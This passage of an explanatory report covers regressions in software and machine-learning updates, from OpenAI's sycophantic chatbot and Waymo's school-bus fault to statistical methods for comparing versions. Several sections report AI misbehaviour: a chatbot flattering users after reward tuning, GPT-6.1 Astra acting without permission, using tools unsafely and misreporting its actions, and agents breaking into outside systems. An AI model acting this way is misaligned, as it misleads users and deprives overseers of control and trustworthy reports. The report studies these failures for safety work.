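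OpenAI trained the update by giving each of the model's answers a score, called a reward, which made the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main part of the reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users may also prefer a flattering chatbot in an A/B test, so the sycophancy that the ratings had encouraged was likely to improve the update's results in the user trial.

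The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. That is easier to see in hindsight, because testers may well have had vague doubts about harmless updates too, and a company that stopped every release over such doubts would seldom release anything. But these testers had noticed something that no other test was designed to measure, which gave OpenAI a reason to design a test for it before releasing the update.

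Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers from early August to early September 2025, though the models themselves were not at fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the servers and software that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and a third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next words, and other software picks one, so a fault in that software can spoil the text even when every parameter of the model is correct.

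Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. The decline in quality at first looked like normal variation, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the last week. Another ran from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had measures in place against every cause by 12 September and closed the incident five days later.

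Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities including Austin, Texas, could do physical harm. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus is showing its stop signals. In September 2025, some of the taxis began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too soon.

Waymo explains the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classed a waiting Waymo car as an obstacle to the bus, so the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo does not state whether it had retrained a model or changed the code around one, but automated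 cars commonly use learned models for such predictions. Either way, the error was a regression, because the cars had not made it before the release.

Most of the fleet received the new software in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating why the cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In December it declared a recall, the formal procedure for a safety defect, although every car already had the correction.

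### Whether Waymo's correction worked

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses, but this alone does not show that the correction failed. The Austin school district complained of five violations after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Some of those may have involved cars that did not yet have the correction, since installation took until 17 November. This cannot explain later violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports one on 12 January 2026 and a total of 24 in Austin by the middle of that month.

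The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had corrected. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, reconstructed the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The board's findings are preliminary, but on this account the car could have passed the bus even if the November correction had worked as Waymo intended.

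In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction was adequate. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the incident total is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

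The correction could have prevented most violations even if most of the recorded incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. If there had been 10 incidents a month before the correction and 3 a month afterwards, there would have been 20 incidents in the two months before it and 27 in the nine months of school after it.

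Waymo's defence makes this reading harder to accept. If all the later incidents happened before the end of March, they fell within about four and a half months. If there were also more of them than in the two months before the correction, the monthly rate fell by little more than half at most. This estimate doesn't account for school holidays or changes in the number of cars, and incidents may have continued after March without leading to citations. Without the confidential count, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether the correction was nearly complete or left much of the problem in place.

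### The six cases side by side

The durations in this table run from the release of the faulty update to its withdrawal or correction, where the companies have published those dates.

| Case | What changed | Gap in testing | How the failure showed | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A file describing attack techniques | Only wildcards in the 21st field, and no staged release | Computers crashed | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | Withdrawal of the file |
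| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Trading code, missing from one server | No check of the installation, no retest of old code | Millions of unwanted trades | 45 minutes | Knight stopped the orders but kept the losses |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions, which altered a model's feature file | No check that stopped an oversized file | Error pages, and false bot scores on older software | About 3 hours, nearly 6 to full recovery | Return to an earlier file |
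| OpenAI, April 2025 | Further training with a changed reward | No adequate test for sycophancy | Flattery and bad advice | About 4 days | Rollback to the previous version |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Infrastructure that runs the models | Internal checks did not catch it for weeks | Some answers became worse | About 5 weeks | Separate corrections for three bugs |
| Waymo, September 2025 | Prediction of other road users | Validation did not expose the conflict with an existing feature | Cars passed stopped school buses | About 2 months in wide use | A corrected release, whose adequacy NHTSA is examining |

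### Where the comparison holds

In all three ordinary cases, a step that looked minor got less testing than a new version of the program would have. CrowdStrike tested and staged its program but not the files the program read. Cloudflare's outage began with database permissions, and Knight's with copying code to a server. These companies had careful procedures for changes they thought of as software, but a data file or a permission can stop a system as completely as a bad line of code. The worst thing a change could make the system do is a better guide to how much testing it needs than whether the change looks like software.

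Developers of learning systems have many more chances to make this mistake. Changing a threshold or rewording a prompt takes minutes but can affect every case. Servers can also cause faults, as Anthropic's did, and tests run only when there is a new model would have missed those. The other two learning cases fit the pattern less well, because OpenAI put its update through its usual evaluations and Waymo's fault came in an ordinary software release.

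Testing the changed part on its own would not have been enough in most of these cases either. In four of the six, an update set off something that had been harmless for months or longer: Knight's old code, Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, Waymo's rule about blocking buses, and CrowdStrike's missing value, which did not matter until a file required it. Each new part might have passed a test of its own. CrowdStrike's July file matched the template's written definition, and Waymo's new predictions may well have been more accurate on average than the old ones. To find such faults, testers have to run the whole system with the new part in it, under conditions that make the parts interact.

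Another similarity is that a faulty update gives every copy of the system the same fault. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company by pointing out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. The comparison is fair for totals but not for rates, because there are far more human drivers. But human drivers make their mistakes independently, whereas one software release gave Waymo's whole fleet the same fault.

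Fleets of ordinary computers can fail together even faster, as those running CrowdStrike's software did. A fault that reaches only part of a fleet can still be serious. Knight lost its money because one server was running different code from the others. Anthropic's bugs lasted longer partly because they affected only some requests, so most users had nothing to complain about at any given moment.

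Both kinds of failure also came with warnings that did not count as failed tests. Knight's system had produced error messages, OpenAI's testers had expressed unease, and Anthropic's users had complained for weeks. None of these warnings automatically stopped or reversed a release, so each depended on someone taking it seriously while the official measurements looked normal. Developers of learning systems probably rely more on such informal warnings, because they cannot write a test for every kind of behaviour they would object to.

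### Where the comparison fails

The failures of ordinary software lasted minutes or hours, while those of machine learning systems lasted days, weeks or months. The main reason is that crashes are easier to detect. Anyone can see that a computer showing an error screen isn't working, and a company can program its monitoring to raise an alarm when thousands of machines go offline. A flattering answer produces no error code and may look reasonable on its own, so only a reader who compares many answers will see that the model now agrees with almost everything.

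Small declines in quality are especially hard to see because a language model's output varies even without a fault. Suppose that users normally find 10% of answers unsatisfactory and a fault raises this to 11%. To be reasonably sure of noticing the change, a developer would have to grade about 15,000 answers from before the fault and another 15,000 from after it. This hypothetical example shows how Anthropic's engineers could mistake a real fault for normal variation while some users were sure that something had changed.

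The six cases exaggerate this difference because they were chosen for being well known. Ordinary software can also be wrong without crashing, as when a payroll program rounds everyone's tax incorrectly for years, but such errors rarely become famous on the day they start. In Cloudflare's outage, the same file crashed one version of its software and made another produce false scores. Knight's program kept running, and the losses made the error obvious. The speed of discovery therefore depends more on how easily people can recognise a wrong result than on whether the system learned its behaviour. Wrong results from learning systems are harder to recognise because developers tend to use these systems for tasks in which the right answer is hard to write down.

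Once someone has noticed a failure, ordinary software is much easier to diagnose because engineers can compare two versions of the code line by line. Comparing the files on Knight's servers would have identified the server with the old code, and CrowdStrike traced its crash to a single attempt to read a value that was not there. Comparing the parameters of two trained models would mostly show that many numbers had changed slightly. OpenAI had complete access to its model, training data and reward, but its explanation remains tentative. It "believes" that the changes weakened the main reward, thinks that user ratings "likely" made the problem worse, and has seen the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations contribute in some cases.

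Waymo's engineers did much better at finding the cause, which suggests that a system's design matters as well as whether it has learned parts. Their software makes decisions in steps that people defined, such as predicting what the bus will do and deciding whether the car is blocking it, so they could look at a recorded incident and see which step had gone wrong. OpenAI's chatbot has no separate step for agreeing with the user that an engineer could examine. Building a system from parts with understandable outputs won't prevent regressions, but it can make their causes quicker to find.

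The largest difference is in how anyone can know that a correction is complete. CrowdStrike changed its tools to compare the number of fields with the number of values whenever it builds the program. It then checked every other template on every platform for the same mismatch and found none. It also made the program refuse to read past the end of the list. An engineer who inspects these changes can see that this crash cannot happen again, whatever files the company sends out, which no amount of testing with sample files could show.

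Such an inspection covers one fault, not the safety of the whole system. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks after recovering from the first. But removing faults permanently, one after another, is still a gain. The developers of a learning system often cannot be sure they have removed even one, because a fault such as "drives past school buses" describes behaviour that may have many causes. Waymo could inspect its new rule and confirm that a car no longer prioritises clearing the way for a bus, but that does not establish that the car will recognise the bus's signals in low sun, or that a remote assistant will answer correctly.

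Trials can only partly fill this gap, because the failures were rare. Peña says that Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, the cars would have had 14,000 encounters in the roughly seven weeks when the 12 citations occurred, or one citation in nearly 1,200 encounters. If Waymo had tested its correction in 1,000 such encounters and the correction did nothing, there would still have been about a 40% chance that the cars passed every test. The true failure rate was probably higher than the citation rate, since some violations must have gone unrecorded. Engineers who know the cause of a failure can also stage the situations most likely to provoke it, but they learn little from those tests about causes they have not thought of.

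Restoring the old version avoids part of this problem, because its developers already know how it behaves. OpenAI could end the flattery within days without fully understanding it. Waymo said its version from before 20 August did not show the school-bus fault, but it released a corrected version instead of going back. The corrected version kept the other improvements but needed new evidence. Rolling back does not undo harm already done, such as Knight's trades, the machines CrowdStrike crashed or the advice ChatGPT gave in those four days.

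A developer that can neither inspect a correction nor test it fully can still restrict the system's use until more evidence comes in. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when the company announced the recall, it declined to suspend service because it believed its corrections were sufficient. In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars had trouble recognising construction zones on freeways. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, it began to resume that service on 25 June, with software that recognises such zones better and slows down when a car may be in one. It also added ways to steer cars away from planned construction and gave remote assistants a larger role. A similar pause while school buses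 were running would have cost Waymo a few hours of business a day, and any remaining fault would have appeared in tests rather than near children.

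## Testing the new version against the old one before release

Restricting a system's use gives its developer time, but the developer still has to decide whether the new version is fit to replace the old one. Most of the evidence for that decision comes from running the two versions side by side before release. The developer first records what changed and lists the behaviours that the change could affect. It then reruns a fixed set of tests, compares both versions on the same cases, and examines subgroups and dangerous cases separately. Finally, it applies release criteria that it wrote before seeing any results.

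### Recording the change and listing what it could affect

The record should let the developer rebuild both versions exactly. It covers the training data, code, settings, random seed, thresholds and any prompt, as well as the servers and software that run the model, where Anthropic's bugs of 2025 arose. When OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's evaluation scores around the model's launch in September 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. The result depends on the checkpoint (the parameters saved at a particular moment in training), the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) and the individual run. If a team tests the new version with a different scaffold from the one it used for the old version, it may mistake a difference between scaffolds for a difference between models. It should therefore test the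 old version again alongside the new one.

Testing a retrained model also requires a control, which the developer can make by repeating the old version's training with only the random seed changed. The developer then counts the cases that the old version got right and this copy gets wrong. If the real update introduces about as many new errors, most of them probably come from retraining itself, and removing the new data would not get rid of them. Training a very large model twice costs too much for most developers, so this check suits small models better.

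If an update contains several changes, the developer should test each one alone and then all of them together.

The list of affected behaviours has to cover more for some changes than for others. If the braking system's threshold drops from 50% confidence to 40%, only scenes that the detector scores between 40% and 50% can come out differently, so the team can find all of these in its recordings and review them. A new detector could change the result in any scene. Adding a category can worsen results on the old ones, and rewording a prompt could affect every answer a chatbot gives.

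For each behaviour on the list, the team notes who or what relies on it and the worst that could happen if the new version gets it wrong. Incident reports, user complaints and other teams' software are good places to look for behaviours that nobody meant to change. The list will still have gaps, like the one that let GPT-4o's flattery reach users. The team should therefore also have some people simply use the new version and report anything that seems odd, early enough to write a proper test for it.

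### The regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun on every new version to find regressions. Xie and colleagues suggest building it either from ordinary held-out examples or from a collection of critical use cases. Keeping both and reporting them separately is better. Held-out examples help estimate how often the system is wrong in normal use. Critical cases can't be used for that estimate, because someone chose them for their importance, but they show whether a particular dangerous failure has come back.

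After every known failure, the developer should add test scenes to the critical collection. After a near miss with a child in fog, for example, it would add the recorded scene and variations with different clothing, distances and thicknesses of fog. The variations matter because training can correct the system's response to one scene without correcting its response to similar ones. For the same reason, the developer should keep all of these scenes out of the training data. To train on the failure, it needs to collect or generate other examples.

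For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions) that it had found in earlier rounds of testing, and used automated attackers to search for new ones. Rerunning the old jailbreaks could show only that known weaknesses had not reopened, and people who attack a model will also try new methods.

An ordinary program normally passes every test in its regression suite, and a single failure is enough to stop the release. A pedestrian detector or a language model will probably never pass every test in a large suite, so its developer has to decide beforehand which tests the new version must pass and which only count towards an overall pass rate. Otherwise, a team used to seeing 200 failures may not notice when the latest 200 include a failure to detect a child in clear daylight.

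### Comparing the versions case by case

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the new model fixed 500 of the old one's errors and made 300 new ones. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, helps to decide whether luck could explain such a gain. It leaves out the cases that both versions got right or both got wrong, since these favour neither. On the other 800, exactly one version was right. If the two were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and the new version would win about 400 of them, give or take 14 (the standard deviation for 800 tosses). It won 500, about seven standard deviations more than expected. The test statistic is the square of that distance, and there is a quick way to calculate it:

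(500 − 300)² ÷ (500 + 300) = 40,000 ÷ 800 = 50

If the two versions were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of comparisons and would reach 50 in fewer than one in a hundred billion. The new model is therefore clearly better overall, although it still makes 300 new errors.

Running both versions on the same cases makes small improvements easier to detect. If the new version fixes 50 of the old version's errors on 1,000 cases and makes 30 new ones, McNemar's test statistic is 5, which passes the usual threshold of 3.84. If the team had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 cases and found accuracies of 90% and 92%, the equivalent statistic would be only about 2.4, because one set might have been easier. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so fifty frames from one video of the same pedestrian should count as closer to one case than to fifty.

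Many real updates give far less clear results than the example. Sheng and Lu report enough figures to apply the test to their multiple-choice results. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 fixed about 428 answers and introduced about 365 new errors, for a statistic of about 5. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 fixed roughly 259 answers and introduced roughly 277 new errors, for a statistic of about 0.6. The test does not distinguish the two Llama versions, even though more than 500 answers changed between right and wrong.

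McNemar's test gives every error the same weight. An update that fixed 1,000 cases and broke 800 would score 22, well above the threshold, whatever those 800 cases were. The team therefore has to read the new errors, and three hundred is few enough to read one by one. Some will be mistakes in the test set's answer key and some will be matters of opinion, which leaves a shorter list of errors that could hurt someone.

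### Dangerous cases and release criteria

Suppose the 10,000 cases are camera images for a pedestrian detector, and 400 of them show children. The old version gets 380 of these right. The new one fixes 4 of the old errors but makes 18 new ones, so it gets 366 right. Accuracy on children falls from 95% to 91.5%, while overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. McNemar's test statistic for the children alone is 8.9, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The update would still pass a release criterion based on overall accuracy.

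An update can also make a system worse on a small group of images without the change being statistically significant. If there were only 40 images of children at night, and the new version missed five children the old one had detected but corrected none of the old one's misses, an exact version of the test would put the probability of a result this lopsided arising by chance at about 6%. A team that acted only on results below 5% would ignore the five newly missed children. It would do better to collect more night images and treat the loss as real until results on those images show otherwise.

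Checking many groups can produce false alarms. If the team compares the versions in 20 groups at the 5% significance level, about one group will appear to have changed even if none has. The usual remedy is to name a few critical groups in advance and hold the update to strict limits in those groups. The team then needs to confirm any surprising result in the other groups on fresh cases before acting on it.

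The developer needs one criterion for average performance and another for losses in critical cases. A limit on losses is not enough by itself. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer could eliminate negative flips, the cases that go from right to wrong, by copying the old model, but this would improve nothing. For the pedestrian detector, the developer might require a clear overall gain and no more than eight new errors on the 400 images of children. The update described above fails the second requirement. A candidate that fixed 350 errors and made 200 new ones, including 6 on children, would pass both. The developer should release it even though its overall accuracy of 91.5% is lower than that of the update that failed.

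A limit of zero new errors on children would block nearly every update, including those that saved more children than they endangered. Yan and colleagues found that changing only the random seed produced about 30% of the new errors expected from unrelated models. At that rate, just retraining a detector that is right on 95% of the children would cause new errors on about 6 of the 400 images. The developer can keep a limit of zero for a short list of inexcusable failures, such as missing a child standing in front of the car in daylight.

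A developer can also find no loss without showing that there is none. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that the developer agrees in advance to accept. Suppose the margin for children is two percentage points, and on 100 images the update fixes two errors and makes two new ones. The measured change is zero, but with so few images, a true loss of almost four points would still be consistent with the result. The developer has therefore not shown that any loss is within the margin, and needs to test the update on more images.

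The developer has to set all these numbers before the tests, because it is easy to find reasons to excuse a bad result afterwards. With a launch date set, a team may start to blame 18 new errors on children on unusual images. The team can still change a criterion that proves mistaken, but it should put the change and the reasons in writing, and then test on cases it has not yet seen.

### Reusing the same test set

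A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate updates, none of them better than the old version, and runs them all on the same 1,000 cases. Each candidate fixes about 40 errors and makes about 40 new ones, with some variation by chance. The luckiest of the 20 will look about 1.2 percentage points better than the old version, on average. If the team releases that candidate, users will not get the apparent gain. Testing on 10,000 cases would shrink the false gain to about 0.4 points but would not remove it.

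The same thing happens when the 20 attempts are monthly updates, if the team keeps those that score well and drops the rest. The problem gets worse if developers study the failed cases and adjust the next version until it passes them. The score on those cases then rises faster than performance on new ones, even if nobody trains on the test set directly.

The standard protection is a sealed test set that the team uses once, for the final decision, after choosing a candidate with other data. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) chose their settings on one set of examples and reported results on a separate set of 4,000. A company that releases updates every month will eventually make a sealed set unreliable through repeated use, so it has to keep adding recent cases, which also helps against drift. If it must reuse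 a set, it can require stronger evidence. With 20 attempts, dividing the 5% threshold by 20 raises the value that McNemar's statistic must exceed from 3.84 to about 9.1. The update with a statistic of 50 would still pass easily, but the Qwen update would fail.

Regression suites are still worth rerunning. A suite of known failures is useful because it stays the same, and a version that fails an old test has got worse at something that matters. But a high pass rate on a suite that the team has worked on for years is weak evidence of how often the system will fail on new inputs.

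### Answers that vary between runs

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. Suppose both versions answer a question correctly in 90% of runs. If the tester asks each version once, there is a 9% chance that the old one will be right and the new one wrong. With 10,000 such questions, the tester would count about 900 negative flips between two versions that perform identically.

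Sheng and Lu avoided random variation between runs by making the models always choose the most probable next word. Their results are repeatable, but people who use the same models with random choice will get different answers. A developer should test at least partly with the settings its users will have, and run each question many times. If the old version is right in 18 of 20 runs and the new one in 16, the difference could easily be luck, but a drop to 8 could not. Sheng and Lu mention work by Cacioli (2026), who adapted the Reliable Change Index to judge such changes on individual questions and argues that repeated runs are more reliable than counting flips from single runs.

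Testers can also run the old version against itself. Any answers that flip between those runs are noise, so testers can attribute flips to the update only if the new version produces clearly more of them. When they calculate overall accuracy, they should first average the runs for each question, because asking 1,000 questions 20 times does not produce 20,000 independent results.

When a failure must not happen, the developer should judge a version by its worst test run rather than its average. For example, an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might delete files without permission in 1 run out of 20. The chance of missing this in testing is 95% with one run, 36% with 20 runs and about 5% with 60.

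### Reducing the number of flips

A developer who finds too many new errors can try to reduce them by retraining the new version. One method is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Plain distillation from the old version would also copy its mistakes, so Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation. It penalises the new model for departing from the old one on any training example, and the penalty is six times as heavy where the old one was right. When they retrained the same image model this way, negative flips fell from 6.4% of cases to 2.4%, and the error rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points.

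The result depends on how the examples are weighted. Plain distillation reduced flips only to 3.9%. Penalising departures from the old model only where it was right left flips at 5.3%, apparently because the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to reproduce its successes. Making the extra weight four times larger raised flips to 6.9%, which is higher than with no treatment.

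Distillation can also reduce the accuracy gained from a better model. In one experiment, a larger model trained on more data was 11.5 percentage points more accurate than the old one. Focal distillation cut its new errors from 3.6% to 2.4%, but also reduced its accuracy advantage to 7.8 points.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models, so one model's peculiar errors matter less. Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 image models with another and found flips in only 1.7% of cases. The ensembles were also more accurate than single models, which explains only part of the reduction. An ensemble of 16 needs about 16 times the computation of a single model, and the 1.7% figure applies only if the old version was also an ensemble. Xie and colleagues had five language models vote, which cut flips by 56% when the new models were the same size as the old one,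 but by only 21% when they were larger. Distillation cut flips by 31% when the new model was the same size and 36% when it was larger. These are averages over seven tasks, and on two of them, distillation to a model of the same size increased flips slightly.

Weight interpolation costs the least. The developer fine-tunes the old model on the updated data and then sets each parameter somewhere between its old and new values:

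merged value = α × old value + (1 − α) × new value

If α, the old model's weight in the average, is 0.3, a parameter that was 0.20 in the old model and 0.40 in the new one becomes 0.34 in the merged model. Setting α to 1 gives the old model, and setting it to 0 gives the new one. The developer can try different values without retraining, and the merged model runs as fast as either of the others. Schumann and colleagues found that this works only if the new model's training starts from the old model. A model trained separately reaches different parameters that work equally well, but the values halfway between the two sets work badly.

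They tested the method on small text classifiers, using three collections of texts and two kinds of update: more data and new categories. Flips fell by more than half in five of the six experiments, but there was no improvement in the sixth, a news classifier that gained a category. They describe accuracy as maintained where its margin of error overlaps with that of an ordinary update, which is slightly generous. For a classifier of banking requests, the merged model had fewer flips than the ordinary update (0.8% instead of 3.0%) but lower accuracy (85.5% instead of 86.2%), so it lost about a fifth of the accuracy the update had gained.

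New categories are also difficult for focal distillation. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of categories, it reduced flips only from 8.1% to 7.4%. Ricci and colleagues designed a method for this case that adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training. To get the old categories right, the model must then learn to recognise them by a wider margin, which it keeps when the bonus is removed. The bonus alone would make the model poor at the new categories, so the model also learns from a second model trained normally on all the categories.

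In the table below, each pair of figures compares an ordinary update with one that used the method.

| Method | Update | Negative flips | Accuracy | Main cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Same image model, retrained | 6.4% → 2.4% | 69.7% → 69.5% | Old model must run during training | Yan and colleagues |
| Focal distillation | Larger image model | 4.9% → 2.9% | 74.2% → 73.5% | Old model must run during training | Yan and colleagues |
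| Ensemble of 16 | Same image model, retrained | 6.4% → 1.7% | 69.7% → 74.0% | About 16 times the computation in use | Yan and colleagues |
| Distillation | Larger language model | 4.6% → 2.9% | 86.1% → 87.3% | Longer training | Xie and colleagues |
| Ensemble of 5 | Larger language model | 4.6% → 3.6% | 86.1% → 86.7% | 5 times the computation in use | Xie and colleagues |
| Bonus for new categories | Image model with added categories | 9.2% → 6.1% | 67.1% → 67.2% | Training a second model | Ricci and colleagues |
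| Weight interpolation | Banking requests, more data | 3.0% → 0.8% | 86.2% → 85.5% | None in use | Schumann and colleagues |
| Weight interpolation | News articles, added category | 3.5% → 3.6% | 87.9% → 87.6% | None in use | Schumann and colleagues |

All these figures come from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, so they are weak evidence about chatbots and agents. They also count every flip equally, however serious it is. An update could introduce a third as many new errors and still make all of them on cases involving children, so a model treated with any of these methods needs the same tests as an untreated one.

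### Predicting which answers have flipped

If some flips will remain whatever the developer does, knowing which answers they affect would let the system send those requests to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu (August 2026) looked for a signal that would identify those answers. They added the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 to their five same-family updates. This was a boundary case because the newer model was so much stronger. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

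Sheng and Lu considered two kinds of signal. Some measure one model's confidence in its answer, such as the probability it gives to the option it chooses. Others compare the two versions, for instance by how much less probability the old model gives to the new one's answer. They scored each signal by AUC, the measure used for the sepsis models, which here shows how well the signal ranks flips above answers that stayed right. They also checked whether each signal added information beyond the new model's confidence.

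No signal worked well on every test. On the larger set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence did well by itself, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85, and it was usually enough for school mathematics too. On harder mathematics, comparing the versions improved the prediction for three of the five pairs. Comparing versions helped most often with programming, where a model can be very confident in a faulty program. In one programming test, confidence had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. However, that test had only 10 to 17 flips per pair, so more data could easily change the results for individual pairs. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

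These results also assume that someone already knows which questions the old model got right, which nobody knows for a user's new question. Without that knowledge, the AUC of confidence on the multiple-choice questions fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because a model is also unsure of the many questions that both versions get wrong, which are not flips. Comparing the versions has a similar weakness, since a large disagreement shows that the answer has changed but not which version is right.

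Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, in three combinations of update and benchmark. When they used a comparison of the two versions as the risk signal, this repaired between 27% and 31% of the flips, while a random choice would have repaired about 10%. It also lost some of the new model's improvements. Overall accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one trial, stayed the same in another, and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The third benchmark has 164 problems, so the gain is three programs. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, which probably makes the signals look better than they are, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

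A developer using this method would have to keep both versions running and pay for both on many requests. For now, the signals seem more useful before release. A team with a million unlabelled recordings can run both versions on them and have people check the cases where the answers differ most, which finds new errors faster than checking at random.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back an update that was more capable than the version it would have replaced. GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of that month, had done well in tests of whether it did only what the user had permitted, and OpenAI had found it better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests included a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its programming tool. The company planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

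GPT-6.1 was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was also more likely to continue without asking for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. The two changes may be connected, since a model that has learned to work around obstacles may treat the need for permission as one. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find.

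The new version was also worse at reporting its own actions. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. This makes the first fault more dangerous, because a user who relies on the agent's account may not find out that it went beyond its instructions. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either behaviour.

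GPT-6.1 would probably have passed if OpenAI had judged the update only on completed tasks. OpenAI stopped it because it did worse than the previous version on two behaviours that the company treated as critical, which OpenAI could see because it had tested both versions for them. These reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the update did, or whether OpenAI set its threshold before seeing the results. The decision also came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, when releasing a model that exceeded its permissions would have been unusually hard to defend.

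OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes the company's plan to look for the cause of the problems and train the model further by rewarding correct behaviour. That training is another update and could bring back the unfinished tasks or break something else, so the retrained model needs the whole comparison again. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and promoted it for professional work such as building financial models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*. A customer deciding whether to switch from GPT-6 Astra would have more reason to ask how the new version did on the two tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

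## How much evidence from the old version still counts

Running two versions on the same 10,000 cases can show which one makes fewer common errors. It reveals almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, because both versions would probably finish the test without one. Evidence about such failures comes mainly from real use, and when an update is ready, nearly all of that use has been of the old version. The developer therefore needs to know how much of the old version's record can count as evidence for the new one.

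### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. After n uses without a failure, a tester can work out how large p could be before such a clean record became a surprise. If a surprise means something with a 5% chance of happening, the limit is the value of p for which

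(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent uses, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If there has been one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

Showing that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 uses without a failure. At 50,000 uses a week, that takes six weeks. If the developer releases an update every week, each version gets only 50,000 uses, and that many uses without a failure can only show that the rate is below 6 in 100,000. Even if the system ran for years without failing, no single version would have been used enough to show that it met the target.

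The numbers are far larger for cars. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examines how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to demonstrate their reliability. It uses the American fatality rate for 2013, which *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. A thousand cars each driving 200 miles a day would need nearly four years to cover that distance, all on the same version of the software.

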